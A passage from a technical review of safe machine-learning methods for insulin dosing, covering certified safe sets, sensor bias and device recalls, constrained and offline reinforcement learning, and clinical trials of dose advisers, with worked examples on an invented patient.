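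The algorithm's guarantee is weaker than TVSafeOpt's because it limits only the share of steps that violate the constraint. The multiplier makes the algorithm more conservative, but it grows only after a violation has occurred. The main experiments used a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, not patients.

### Insulin from earlier doses

The learning algorithms treat each meal as a separate round, but insulin from an earlier dose can still be working when the next meal starts. If the invented patient has one unit left from an earlier correction, a dose of 5.3 units leaves glucose at 53 instead of 93. ESCADA's context leaves out active insulin, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two situations. The calculator that supplied its seeds also left out active insulin.

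Overlapping insulin doses also bias the data an algorithm learns from. A patient with high glucose before dinner has often taken a correction dose in the afternoon, and part of it may still be active. If the algorithm has no record of the correction, it could underestimate how much insulin is needed for meals that start with high glucose. Its dose would then be too small on a day without a correction. These errors don't average out like independent noise, because they depend on the algorithm's own earlier doses.

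Adding active insulin to the context would separate these cases, but it would leave fewer comparable readings for each one, and the amount of active insulin is only estimated from the time since each dose. Cai and colleagues reduce the overlap for basal insulin by learning from overnight readings, when meals and boluses interfere least. Meal doses have no such period, so the program also limits the final bolus according to the insulin still active.

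### Sensor errors and recalls

The proofs assume that errors in the readings average zero and cannot be predicted from earlier errors. A constant error breaks this assumption and may never show up in the record. Suppose the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high and the algorithm's model of the invented patient's response is correct. The patient starts at 145, but the sensor shows 195, so the algorithm gives 6.06 units. Glucose falls to 62.5, and the sensor shows 112.5, exactly on target. More meals would only reduce the model's uncertainty.

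Sensor errors that persist from one reading to the next have a similar effect. Suppose the total error has a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and combines an offset that stays the same while the patient wears the sensor, with a standard deviation of 8, and an error that varies independently between readings, with a standard deviation of 6. After four meals, the average reading has a standard error of 8.5, instead of the 5 it would have if all the error were independent. After forty meals, it is still about 8.

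Sensor delay is a common source of bias. According to WTOP News' *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026), a CGM can lag as much as 15 minutes behind a finger-prick. If glucose is falling by 1.2 mg/dL per minute 150 minutes after a meal, a sensor with that delay reads about 18 mg/dL too high, and the error recurs after every similar meal. The delay affects the lowest reading over six hours less because it mostly shifts the minimum to a later time.

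Sensor faults can cause much larger errors. Abbott recalled about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in November 2025 because they could give falsely low readings. WTOP News reports seven deaths and 860 serious injuries associated with the problem as of 7 January 2026. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, according to EIN Presswire's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*.

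A dosing algorithm would respond to false lows by giving less insulin. With a sensor that reads 80 too low, the invented patient would end every meal at 192.5 while the display showed 112.5. An algorithm with only a lower hard limit would count these doses as safe. KSAT's *Recall issued for certain glucose sensors due to potentially inaccurate readings* (2026) says that false low readings can lead to incorrect treatment. The deaths are a reason to be wary of penalizing high glucose without also setting a hard upper limit.

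Doubtful sensor readings are usually checked with a finger-prick test, which can also fail. North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026) describes a recall of meters that show the same error code for a faulty test strip and for glucose above 600 mg/dL. The manufacturer had reported 114 serious injuries and one death by 16 January 2026. A dosing program that discards every error code as a failed test would miss these extremely high glucose levels.

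Worst-case noise limits offer some protection against bias. LoSBO's limit $E$ holds whether errors cancel out or all go in the same direction. The bounds in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* do too, provided the noise model includes errors as large as the bias. But if glucose has both a lower and an upper limit, noise limits wide enough to cover sensor faults leave almost no usable readings. Checking for faults separately makes more sense, for example by comparing the sensor with a meter at intervals.

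### Patients unlike those in training

Many glucose controllers learn a dosing policy on some patients and then apply it to others. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested how safe such policies remain on new patients. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms with safety constraints on one simulated patient and tested them on nine others.

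One algorithm performed badly even in training. The other seven kept glucose in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time in the training patients, but only 74 to 78 per cent in new patients. Part of this gap may come from test length, since training used single days and the tests on new patients lasted seven days.

Kwon and colleagues also added filters that check each proposed action. One applies fixed rules, such as withholding insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. The other forecasts glucose and discourages doses that look dangerous. The table gives the ranges across the seven algorithms for unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes. Its three columns do not add up to 100, so the event rates are not simple percentages of time.

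| Filter | Time in range | Hypoglycaemic events | Hyperglycaemic events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74–82% | 7.8–13.4% | 0.3–5.4% |
| Fixed rules | 69–83% | 1.8–3.5% | 7.1–16.7% |
| Forecast | 75–88% | 4.0–10.3% | 0.1–5.7% |

The forecasting filter has a proven guarantee. If the probability that a forecast is too high by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $\alpha$, and the filter blocks every dose with a forecast below $70 + \varepsilon$ mg/dL, then each permitted dose keeps glucose above 70 over the forecast period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The experiments used a threshold of 80, so $\varepsilon$ was 10, but the average forecast error in unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes was about 13 mg/dL for adults and 30 for children. With errors that large, a margin of 10 guarantees little, and children again have the least protection.

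Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, trained a controller with a similar filter on two simulated adults and tested it on a third. The third patient spent 3.8 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL according to the paper's text, but 1.68 per cent according to its table. The text compares this with 24.8 per cent for a conventional controller, but that figure matches the table's entry for one of the training patients. The table's figure for the third patient under the conventional controller is 9.99 per cent, so the improvement was smaller than the text suggests. Average time below 70 mg/dL across the adults was 8.83 per cent, more than twice the clinical goal.

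SafeOpt, ESCADA, and Krishnamoorthy and Doyle's method avoid part of this problem by learning each patient's response from that patient's own meals. But the kernel, the slope limit and the rule that supplies the seed still come from other people, and an unusual patient depends on them most at the first few meals, before there are readings to correct them.

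## Safeguards without a certified safe set, in simulation and in patients

A designer who has no reliable seed, slope limit or kernel for a new patient can still restrict a learning algorithm. The program can penalise low glucose heavily, cap the amount of insulin active in the body, limit how much each dose differs from the previous one, or learn from old records instead of by trial and error. These safeguards are mostly easy to explain to a doctor, and nearly all the evidence from patients concerns algorithms that use them. But they don't come with a proof that the next dose will keep glucose above 70 mg/dL.

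### Heavier penalties for low glucose

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to adjust meal doses. In the hours after a meal, the network gains 0.5 points for each sensor reading in range, loses 0.8 for each reading between 180 and 300, and loses 1.5 for each reading between 30 and 70. In ten simulated adults, time in range rose from 74.1 per cent with an ordinary dose calculator to 80.9 per cent with the network, and hypoglycaemia fell.

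Under these scores, bringing a high reading into range gains 1.3 points, and letting an in-range reading become low loses 2. A dose that causes an extra hour of hypoglycaemia therefore still improves the score if it removes more than about 92 minutes of hyperglycaemia. A reading of 35 is penalised no more than one of 69.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimization Assisted Meal Bolus Decision Based on Gaussian Processes Learning*, use a penalty that rises with the size of the error. They square the distance from the target and, for readings below it, multiply the result by a weight. With the settings in their 2026 paper, the weight for a reading $\Delta$ mg/dL below the target is

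$$1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{10-\Delta}}$$

The weight is close to 1 at 5 mg/dL below the target, 3 at 10 mg/dL below and almost 5 at 20 mg/dL below. A reading 20 mg/dL below the target therefore gets about the same penalty as one 45 mg/dL above it.

Their method also penalises uncertainty. It minimises $\ln E[e^{\text{cost}}]$ rather than the average cost of a dose, so bad outcomes get extra weight. Suppose one dose always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average cost of 1, but the first scores 1 and the second 1.43, so the algorithm prefers the first. This is the opposite of the optimism in GP-UCB, and it makes the algorithm less likely to try an unfamiliar dose. That is safer, but the algorithm learns less about other doses.

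### Caps on active insulin and on changes in dose

Insulin acts slowly, so a program that reacts only to current glucose can give a second correction before the first has worked. If the invented patient's glucose is 230 mg/dL between meals, the right correction is 2.9 units. Half an hour later, glucose may have hardly moved, so the program could give another 2.9 units, which would eventually take glucose below zero on the patient's line. A cap of 3 units on active insulin would block nearly all of the second dose.

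*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) puts such a cap around a pump controller whose meal doses come from neural networks. The program continuously estimates active insulin and, when the estimate approaches the maximum, raises the controller's glucose target, which makes the pump suspend delivery. The networks choose from a fixed list of doses that depends on the meal and on glucose beforehand. Patients do not announce meals, so a detector identifies them from the sensor data, except from 11 pm to 6 am, to avoid mistaken boluses overnight.

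In 68 simulated adults, this system kept glucose in range 71.2 per cent of the time, and glucose was below 70 mg/dL 0.9 per cent of the time. A system with announced meals and a standard calculator kept glucose in range 76.2 per cent of the time, with 0.1 per cent below 70, even with errors in the carbohydrate counts. The cap kept low glucose rare but did not fully make up for the missing meal information.

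Cai and colleagues use a different kind of safeguard, a limit on how much the dose can change. Each new dose can differ by up to 3 units from the previous dose for the same meal of the day. The published formula also requires a change of at least 3 units, but this must be a misprint, since the paper describes adjustments of 1 or 2 units. Smaller changes are still penalized. Changing a dose by one unit adds the same penalty as having five of the early readings 40 mg/dL above the target.

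Zhu and colleagues instead tie the dose to the calculator. Their network multiplies each term of the calculator's formula by a number between 0.2 and 2, and they mention keeping the dose within 30 per cent of the calculated dose as another option. While the network adapts to an individual, they add a rule that the multiplier must exceed 1 if glucose is high before the meal and stay below 1 if it is low. This rule is sensible if the calculator is roughly right, but if the calculator gives a patient too much insulin, the rule prevents the network from lowering the dose when glucose is high before the meal.

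The next table applies these limits to the invented patient's usual 40 g meal. The patient took 4 units at the previous one and has no insulin still active. The 6-unit cap is the daytime limit on active insulin in the study by Baldisseri and colleagues, treated here as a hard limit. The last row gives the certified safe set for comparison.

| Limit | Largest dose allowed (units) | Glucose at that dose (mg/dL) |
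|---|---|---|
| Up to twice the calculator's dose | 9.6 | Below zero on the line |
| At most 3 units more than last time | 7.0 | 25 |
| Up to 30 per cent above the calculator's dose | 6.3 | 55 |
| At most 6 units of active insulin | 6.0 | 65 |
| Slope limit of 50 and known direction, four meals at 4 units | 5.3 | 93 |

The first four limits can each allow hypoglycaemia even in a patient whose calculator is perfectly set. They stop gross errors, and the rest of the protection must come from good predictions. Limits in absolute units are especially risky for children. Three extra units would lower glucose by 120 mg/dL in the invented adult but by about 510 mg/dL in a small child with a correction factor of 170 mg/dL per unit. A limit on each change does not restrict the total dose, because two increases of 3 units take it from 4 to 10.

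### Limits on averages and on every step

Constrained reinforcement learning makes the safety limits part of the training. Baldisseri and colleagues built two controllers, one with limits on averages and one with a barrier on every step, and tested them on ten simulated adults. They compared both with an unconstrained learner and the Yale protocol, a rule table for intravenous insulin infusions.

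| Controller | Time at 90–140 mg/dL | Time below 90 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Unconstrained learner | 42.7% | 15.6% |
| Limits on averages | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Barrier on every step | 40.1% | 3.6% |

Both kinds of constraint reduced low readings with little loss of glucose control. The barrier version was also more consistent between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for time below 90, compared with 6.7 for the version with average limits. Because 90 is above the threshold for hypoglycaemia, spending 3.6 per cent of the time below it is not alarming in itself.

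Neither controller fully met its constraint, though. The first had a tolerance of 5 per cent for glucose below 90 and averaged 7.5 per cent. The second was meant to keep glucose from ever falling below 90, but did not. The formal result for the barrier is weaker than the barrier condition, because it covers only the expected next value and allows for some error. For example, if glucose is 120 and the average next value must be at least 117, equal chances of 97 and 137 would satisfy the requirement.

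The constraints also take effect gradually, because the penalty for breaking a limit rises only after the controller has broken it. Training lasted 100 episodes of three simulated days each. Baldisseri and colleagues leave reducing violations during training to future work, so their method is a way to produce a controller in a simulator, whereas SafeOpt is meant to make every trial safe from the start.

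Liu and colleagues add a safety check between the learner and the pump. A neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes under each proposed dose, with a margin for error based on past forecast errors. If the dose fails the check, the program searches for the largest dose below it that passes. Further rules cap active insulin and night-time doses.

The controller kept simulated adults in range 83.75 per cent of the time according to the results table, or 87.9 per cent according to the abstract. Their glucose was still below 70 mg/dL fairly often, at 8.83 per cent of the time, but this was far less than the 21.76 per cent with a conventional controller and the 23.10 per cent with one that combined planning with Thompson sampling.

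Two features of the gate may help explain this. A 30-minute forecast ends long before a dose of insulin has finished acting, so a dose can pass the test and cause low blood glucose two hours later. The program also bypasses the forecast when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to give a large dose.

### Learning from records

Offline reinforcement learning avoids trial doses by learning a dosing policy from doses that patients or doctors have already given and the glucose readings that followed. Robohub's *Machine-learning method used for self-driving cars could improve lives of type-1 diabetes* (2023) describes a University of Bristol study of this approach, led by Harry Emerson. Across 30 simulated patients and 7,000 days of data, the method outperformed a widely used pump algorithm. Children gained the most, spending an extra hour and a half per day in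 the target glucose range.

No patient has to take a risky dose to train an offline learner, but the resulting policy can still recommend a bad dose. If the invented patient's records contain only doses between 3.5 and 4.5 units, any prediction for 7 units is an extrapolation, and the learner cannot test it before making a recommendation.

RL-DITR, an adviser for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, deals with this by staying close to what doctors do. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment. They first fitted a model that predicts how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. The dosing policy then learned by trial and error on this model, so any unsafe doses it tried were only simulated. Training also penalised the policy for choosing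 doses that differed from those the doctors had given.

This second term keeps doses in a plausible range, but it also carries over the doctors' habits, including bad ones. The patient model is another weak point, because its glucose predictions were off by 38 mg/dL on average, about as much as one unit of insulin lowers glucose in the invented patient.

An algorithm that learns from patient records may even conclude that more insulin raises glucose if it does not account for how doctors choose doses. Doctors prescribe larger doses to people who respond weakly to insulin, and those people often still have high glucose afterwards.

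### A model in which more insulin always lowers glucose

Cai and colleagues found that this happens often with an ordinary Gaussian process. When they fitted one to hospital records, only 67.8 per cent of its predictions were physiologically sound in type 1 diabetes, and 59.4 per cent in type 2. To fix this, they build the direction into the model.

The model predicts the change in glucose from one reading to the next as a straight line plus a correction that the Gaussian process learns. The correction is a sum of bumps, one for each of the $N$ past data points, with weights $\alpha_i$. To make predicted glucose fall with every extra unit of insulin, the line has to slope down more steeply than the bumps can slope up. Cai and colleagues therefore require the slope of the line, $a_u$, to satisfy

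$$a_u < -\frac{\sigma_f^2\, e^{-1/2}}{l}\sqrt{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the kernel's variance and $l$ is its length scale for insulin. The fraction is the steepest slope of a single bump with weight 1. A corresponding condition for carbohydrate ensures that a larger meal always raises predicted glucose.

For example, the invented patient's first reading, at 4.81 units, was 20 mg/dL lower than expected. The calculator's line has a slope of −40 mg/dL per unit, and the kernel has a variance of 40² and a length scale of 1. The single bump has a weight of −20/1700, so it can change the slope by at most 11.4 mg/dL per unit. The combined slope stays between about −51 and −29, so the condition holds. With many readings, the condition becomes stricter than necessary because it allows for every bump being steepest at the same dose.

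With the constraint, nearly all predictions on the hospital records were physiologically sound. The average error for post-meal glucose in type 2 diabetes also fell from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. In several examples from the records, the version without the constraint adjusted the dose in the wrong direction.

The constraint does not ensure that the predicted effect has the right size. Suppose the model estimates that a unit lowers the invented patient's glucose by only 15 mg/dL. The patient's glucose is 145 at 4 units, so the model would recommend 6.2 units to reach the target of 112.5, and glucose would end at about 58. The 3-unit limit on changes would also allow this dose.

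In ten simulated adults, the method outperformed an ordinary calculator most when basal insulin was too low. With basal insulin at 80 per cent of the correct rate, time in range was 84.7 per cent, compared with 71.7 per cent for a calculator with the right meal settings. With basal insulin 10 per cent too high, the two were about equal, and the small difference in time below 70 (0.3 against 0.5 per cent) could easily be chance. The simulator does not model long-acting insulin, so these runs tested only the advice on meal doses.

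### Advice compared with hospital records

Cai and colleagues then ran the program on the records of 40 inpatients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. The program learned from each patient's first two days and recommended every later dose. The researchers compared these recommendations with the doses that doctors had prescribed.

| | Type 1, meals | Type 1, basal | Type 2, meals | Type 2, basal |
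|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doses | 504 | 165 | 358 | 125 |
| Average difference (units) | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| Within 20% of the doctor's dose | 65.1% | 83.6% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Same as the doctor's dose | 28.0% | 18.2% | 34.1% | 40.8% |

No patient received any of this advice. The glucose readings in the records followed the doctors' doses, so nobody knows what the program's doses would have done. For meals in type 1 diabetes, 176 of the 504 recommendations differed from the doctor's dose by more than 20 per cent. Whether the program is better or worse than a doctor depends on those cases, and the records can't show which dose would have worked better.

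The agreement also arises partly because the program penalises departures from the previous dose. In these records, that dose was presumably the doctor's own, and doctors often change doses little from day to day. A program that repeated yesterday's dose might also score well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### A weekly dose adviser in a randomised trial

Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, tested their algorithm's advice in a randomized trial with patients. The participants were 84 adults in Montreal with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin and had poor glucose control. All used a glucose sensor and a phone app with a bolus calculator for 12 weeks. For a randomly chosen half, the algorithm also updated the basal dose and meal settings every week.

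The algorithm fits a model of glucose and insulin to the past week's data and estimates which settings would have worked best. It then mixes these with the patient's current settings, giving the estimated settings more weight the better the model explains the data and the more certain the estimate is. Suppose the invented patient's carbohydrate ratio is 10 and the estimate for last week is 8. With a weight of 25 per cent on the estimate, the new ratio is 9.5, and the insulin for a 40 g meal rises from 4 units to 4.2 instead of 5.

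This works a little like a confidence bound, since more uncertainty leads to a smaller change. But it falls back on last week's settings without testing whether those are safe. It also never chooses a dose to gain information, so it learns only from the doses that the current settings produce.

A further rule made the advice less aggressive when glucose after meals was trending low. A clinician also had to approve any setting that had changed by more than 30 per cent since the start or the last approval. Clinicians reviewed 50 such changes and approved them all without modification. That could mean that the advice was good, or that the reviewers had come to trust it. The threshold is also fairly loose, since raising the invented patient's meal insulin by 30 per cent would take glucose to about 65 mg/dL.

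The main outcome was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 8.6 to 8.1 per cent with the algorithm and from 8.6 to 8.5 per cent without it. After adjustment for the starting values, the difference was 0.40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.75. HbA1c rose by at least half a percentage point in 2 per cent of the algorithm group and 21 per cent of the control group.

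The algorithm raised both basal and meal insulin in 12 of its 42 patients, lowered both in 11, and raised one while lowering the other in the remaining 19. A rule to give every patient more insulin, or every patient less, could not have produced this pattern.

The sensor data do not confirm the improvement, since time in, above and below range did not differ between the groups. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that glucose varies too much in people who inject insulin for a trial of this size to detect a difference, and that the early sensor model they used added error. These explanations are plausible, but the HbA1c result only narrowly excludes zero and would be more convincing if the sensor data supported it.

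Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The 42 patients with the algorithm contributed just under ten patient-years, so having no severe episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per patient per year. Both groups spent more than the recommended maximum of 4 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL. The sensor may have exaggerated this, since it showed more low readings than a second type that some participants wore at the same time. The trial gives no sign that the algorithm increased hypoglycaemia, but was too small to rule out a modest increase in severe episodes.

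### Advisers that made no difference

Three earlier randomised trials of dose advisers for people who inject insulin found no improvement in glucose control. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them, the trials of ABC4D and PEPPER. Both advisers use case-based reasoning, which looks up similar past meals and adapts the doses the patient took for them.

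Daytime time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and 1.9 with an ordinary calculator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients accepted 78.7 per cent of ABC4D's meal doses but 93.5 per cent of the ordinary calculator's, and they tended to reduce the doses ABC4D recommended. Being able to refuse a dose gives patients some protection against a bad one, but refusals make an adviser less effective, and they complicate learning if the program doesn't record the dose the patient took.

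PEPPER combined its advice with low-glucose alarms, automatic pump suspension and limits on the recommended bolus. For a typical patient, those limits restricted about 5 per cent of recommendations. Time in range was 62.5 per cent with PEPPER and 58.4 per cent with a standard calculator, a difference that could again be due to chance. The trial ended early because a manufacturer discontinued one of the devices.

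Another trial compared automated adjustment of pump settings with adjustment by physicians. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports the time in range as 50.2 per cent with the program and 51.6 per cent with physicians. Even a program that only matched physicians would be useful to a clinic with too few specialists.

### Doctors who confirm each dose

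In hospital, a doctor can check every recommendation. Wang and colleagues tested RL-DITR in 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes for up to five days. The physician in charge reviewed the advice twice a day, could reject any of it, and adopted 90.2 per cent of it. Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL between the first and last day, and time in range rose from 61 to 86 per cent. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent, and no patient had a severe low.

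There was no control group, and the hospital provided standard meals and scheduled no exercise. Patients admitted to get their glucose under control would probably have improved under their doctors alone. A separate test on past cases is a better guide to the quality of the advice. RL-DITR's doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

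*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a larger study with a control group, a randomised trial of iNCDSS, another adviser for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Rodrigues and colleagues report that after five days, time in range was 76.4 per cent with the program and 73.6 per cent with senior endocrinologists, so the program met the trial's standard for being no worse. Doctors adopted 98.9 per cent of its advice. These trials measure how well a program and a doctor do together, and provide little evidence of how the program would do alone.

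### Basal insulin by fixed rules

Long before these algorithms, doctors adjusted basal insulin with simple tables. Wang and colleagues used one such table as a comparison for RL-DITR:

| Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Change in basal dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | −2 |
| 80–109 | 0 |
| 110–139 | +2 |
| 140–179 | +4 |
| 180 or more | +6 |

The table limits every change to 6 units up or 2 units down, but it has no model of the patient and no margin for uncertainty. Suppose fasting glucose varies from morning to morning with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, and the dose changes after every reading. Increases and decreases then balance when average glucose is about 95 mg/dL. At that average, about one morning in twenty is below 70, not counting the extra variation that the dose changes cause.

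A second rule, for patients who also take meal insulin, raises the basal dose by 20 per cent a day while glucose is above 140 and lowers it by 20 per cent after a low. Five increases in a row would multiply the dose by about 2.5. The rule relies on daily glucose measurements and on lows being mild enough to serve as a warning.

Fixed rules can still work very well if people follow them. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which adults with type 2 diabetes reported their fasting glucose to a voice assistant, which applied dosing rules that clinicians had approved. These patients reached a suitable basal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the group with standard care. Glucose came under control in 81 per cent of the voice-assistant group and 25 per cent of the standard-care group.

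The assistant made an average of 7.3 dose changes per patient, compared with 1.6 under standard care. There was no severe hypoglycaemia, and the rules reduced the dose after milder lows. The program did not learn anything about the patient's response, so the benefit probably came from adjusting doses more often. The trial was small and lasted only eight weeks, but it sets a demanding standard for more complicated methods.

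### Pumps that adapt to the user

The iLet, a pump system from Beta Bionics, adapts its insulin doses to the user automatically. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pools HbA1c results from four trials with 1,130 participants. Compared with standard care, the pump lowered HbA1c by half a standard deviation and raised time in range by slightly more. Time below 70 mg/dL was practically the same.

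The odds of severe hypoglycaemia were 2.2 times as high with the pump, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 5.9. The pooled trials show a clear benefit for average glucose control, but they do not establish whether severe hypoglycaemia becomes more common. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch congress report, describes 90 people who switched to the iLet after 13 weeks of standard care. Their HbA1c improved over the next 13 weeks without an increase in hypoglycaemia.

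A neural network can also copy a controller that already has a record of safe use. An accurate copy doesn't require exploration, but it also repeats the original's mistakes. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a network trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of an established pump algorithm in use. In two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, patients spent 86.1 per cent of the time in range with the copy and 87.3 per cent with the original. Given the same inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.03 units an hour.

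### Certified safe sets and regulation

Rodrigues and colleagues searched up to July 2026 and found seven randomised trials of learning or adaptive insulin systems. They do not describe any of the seven as choosing doses from a certified safe set. The Montreal adviser, which their review does not include, and RL-DITR also rely on other safeguards. Sui and colleagues did use a certified safe set in one patient, but for spinal stimulation.

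Regulators have so far treated some of these systems as medical devices under trial. Health Canada classified the Montreal adviser as a class II investigational device and authorised the study before it began. The patient's settings change every week, but the procedure that changes them can be examined in advance. This would be harder for a program that also revised its own learning rules during use. Robohub notes that pumps based on reinforcement learning would run with little human oversight and need substantial evidence of safety and effectiveness for approval.
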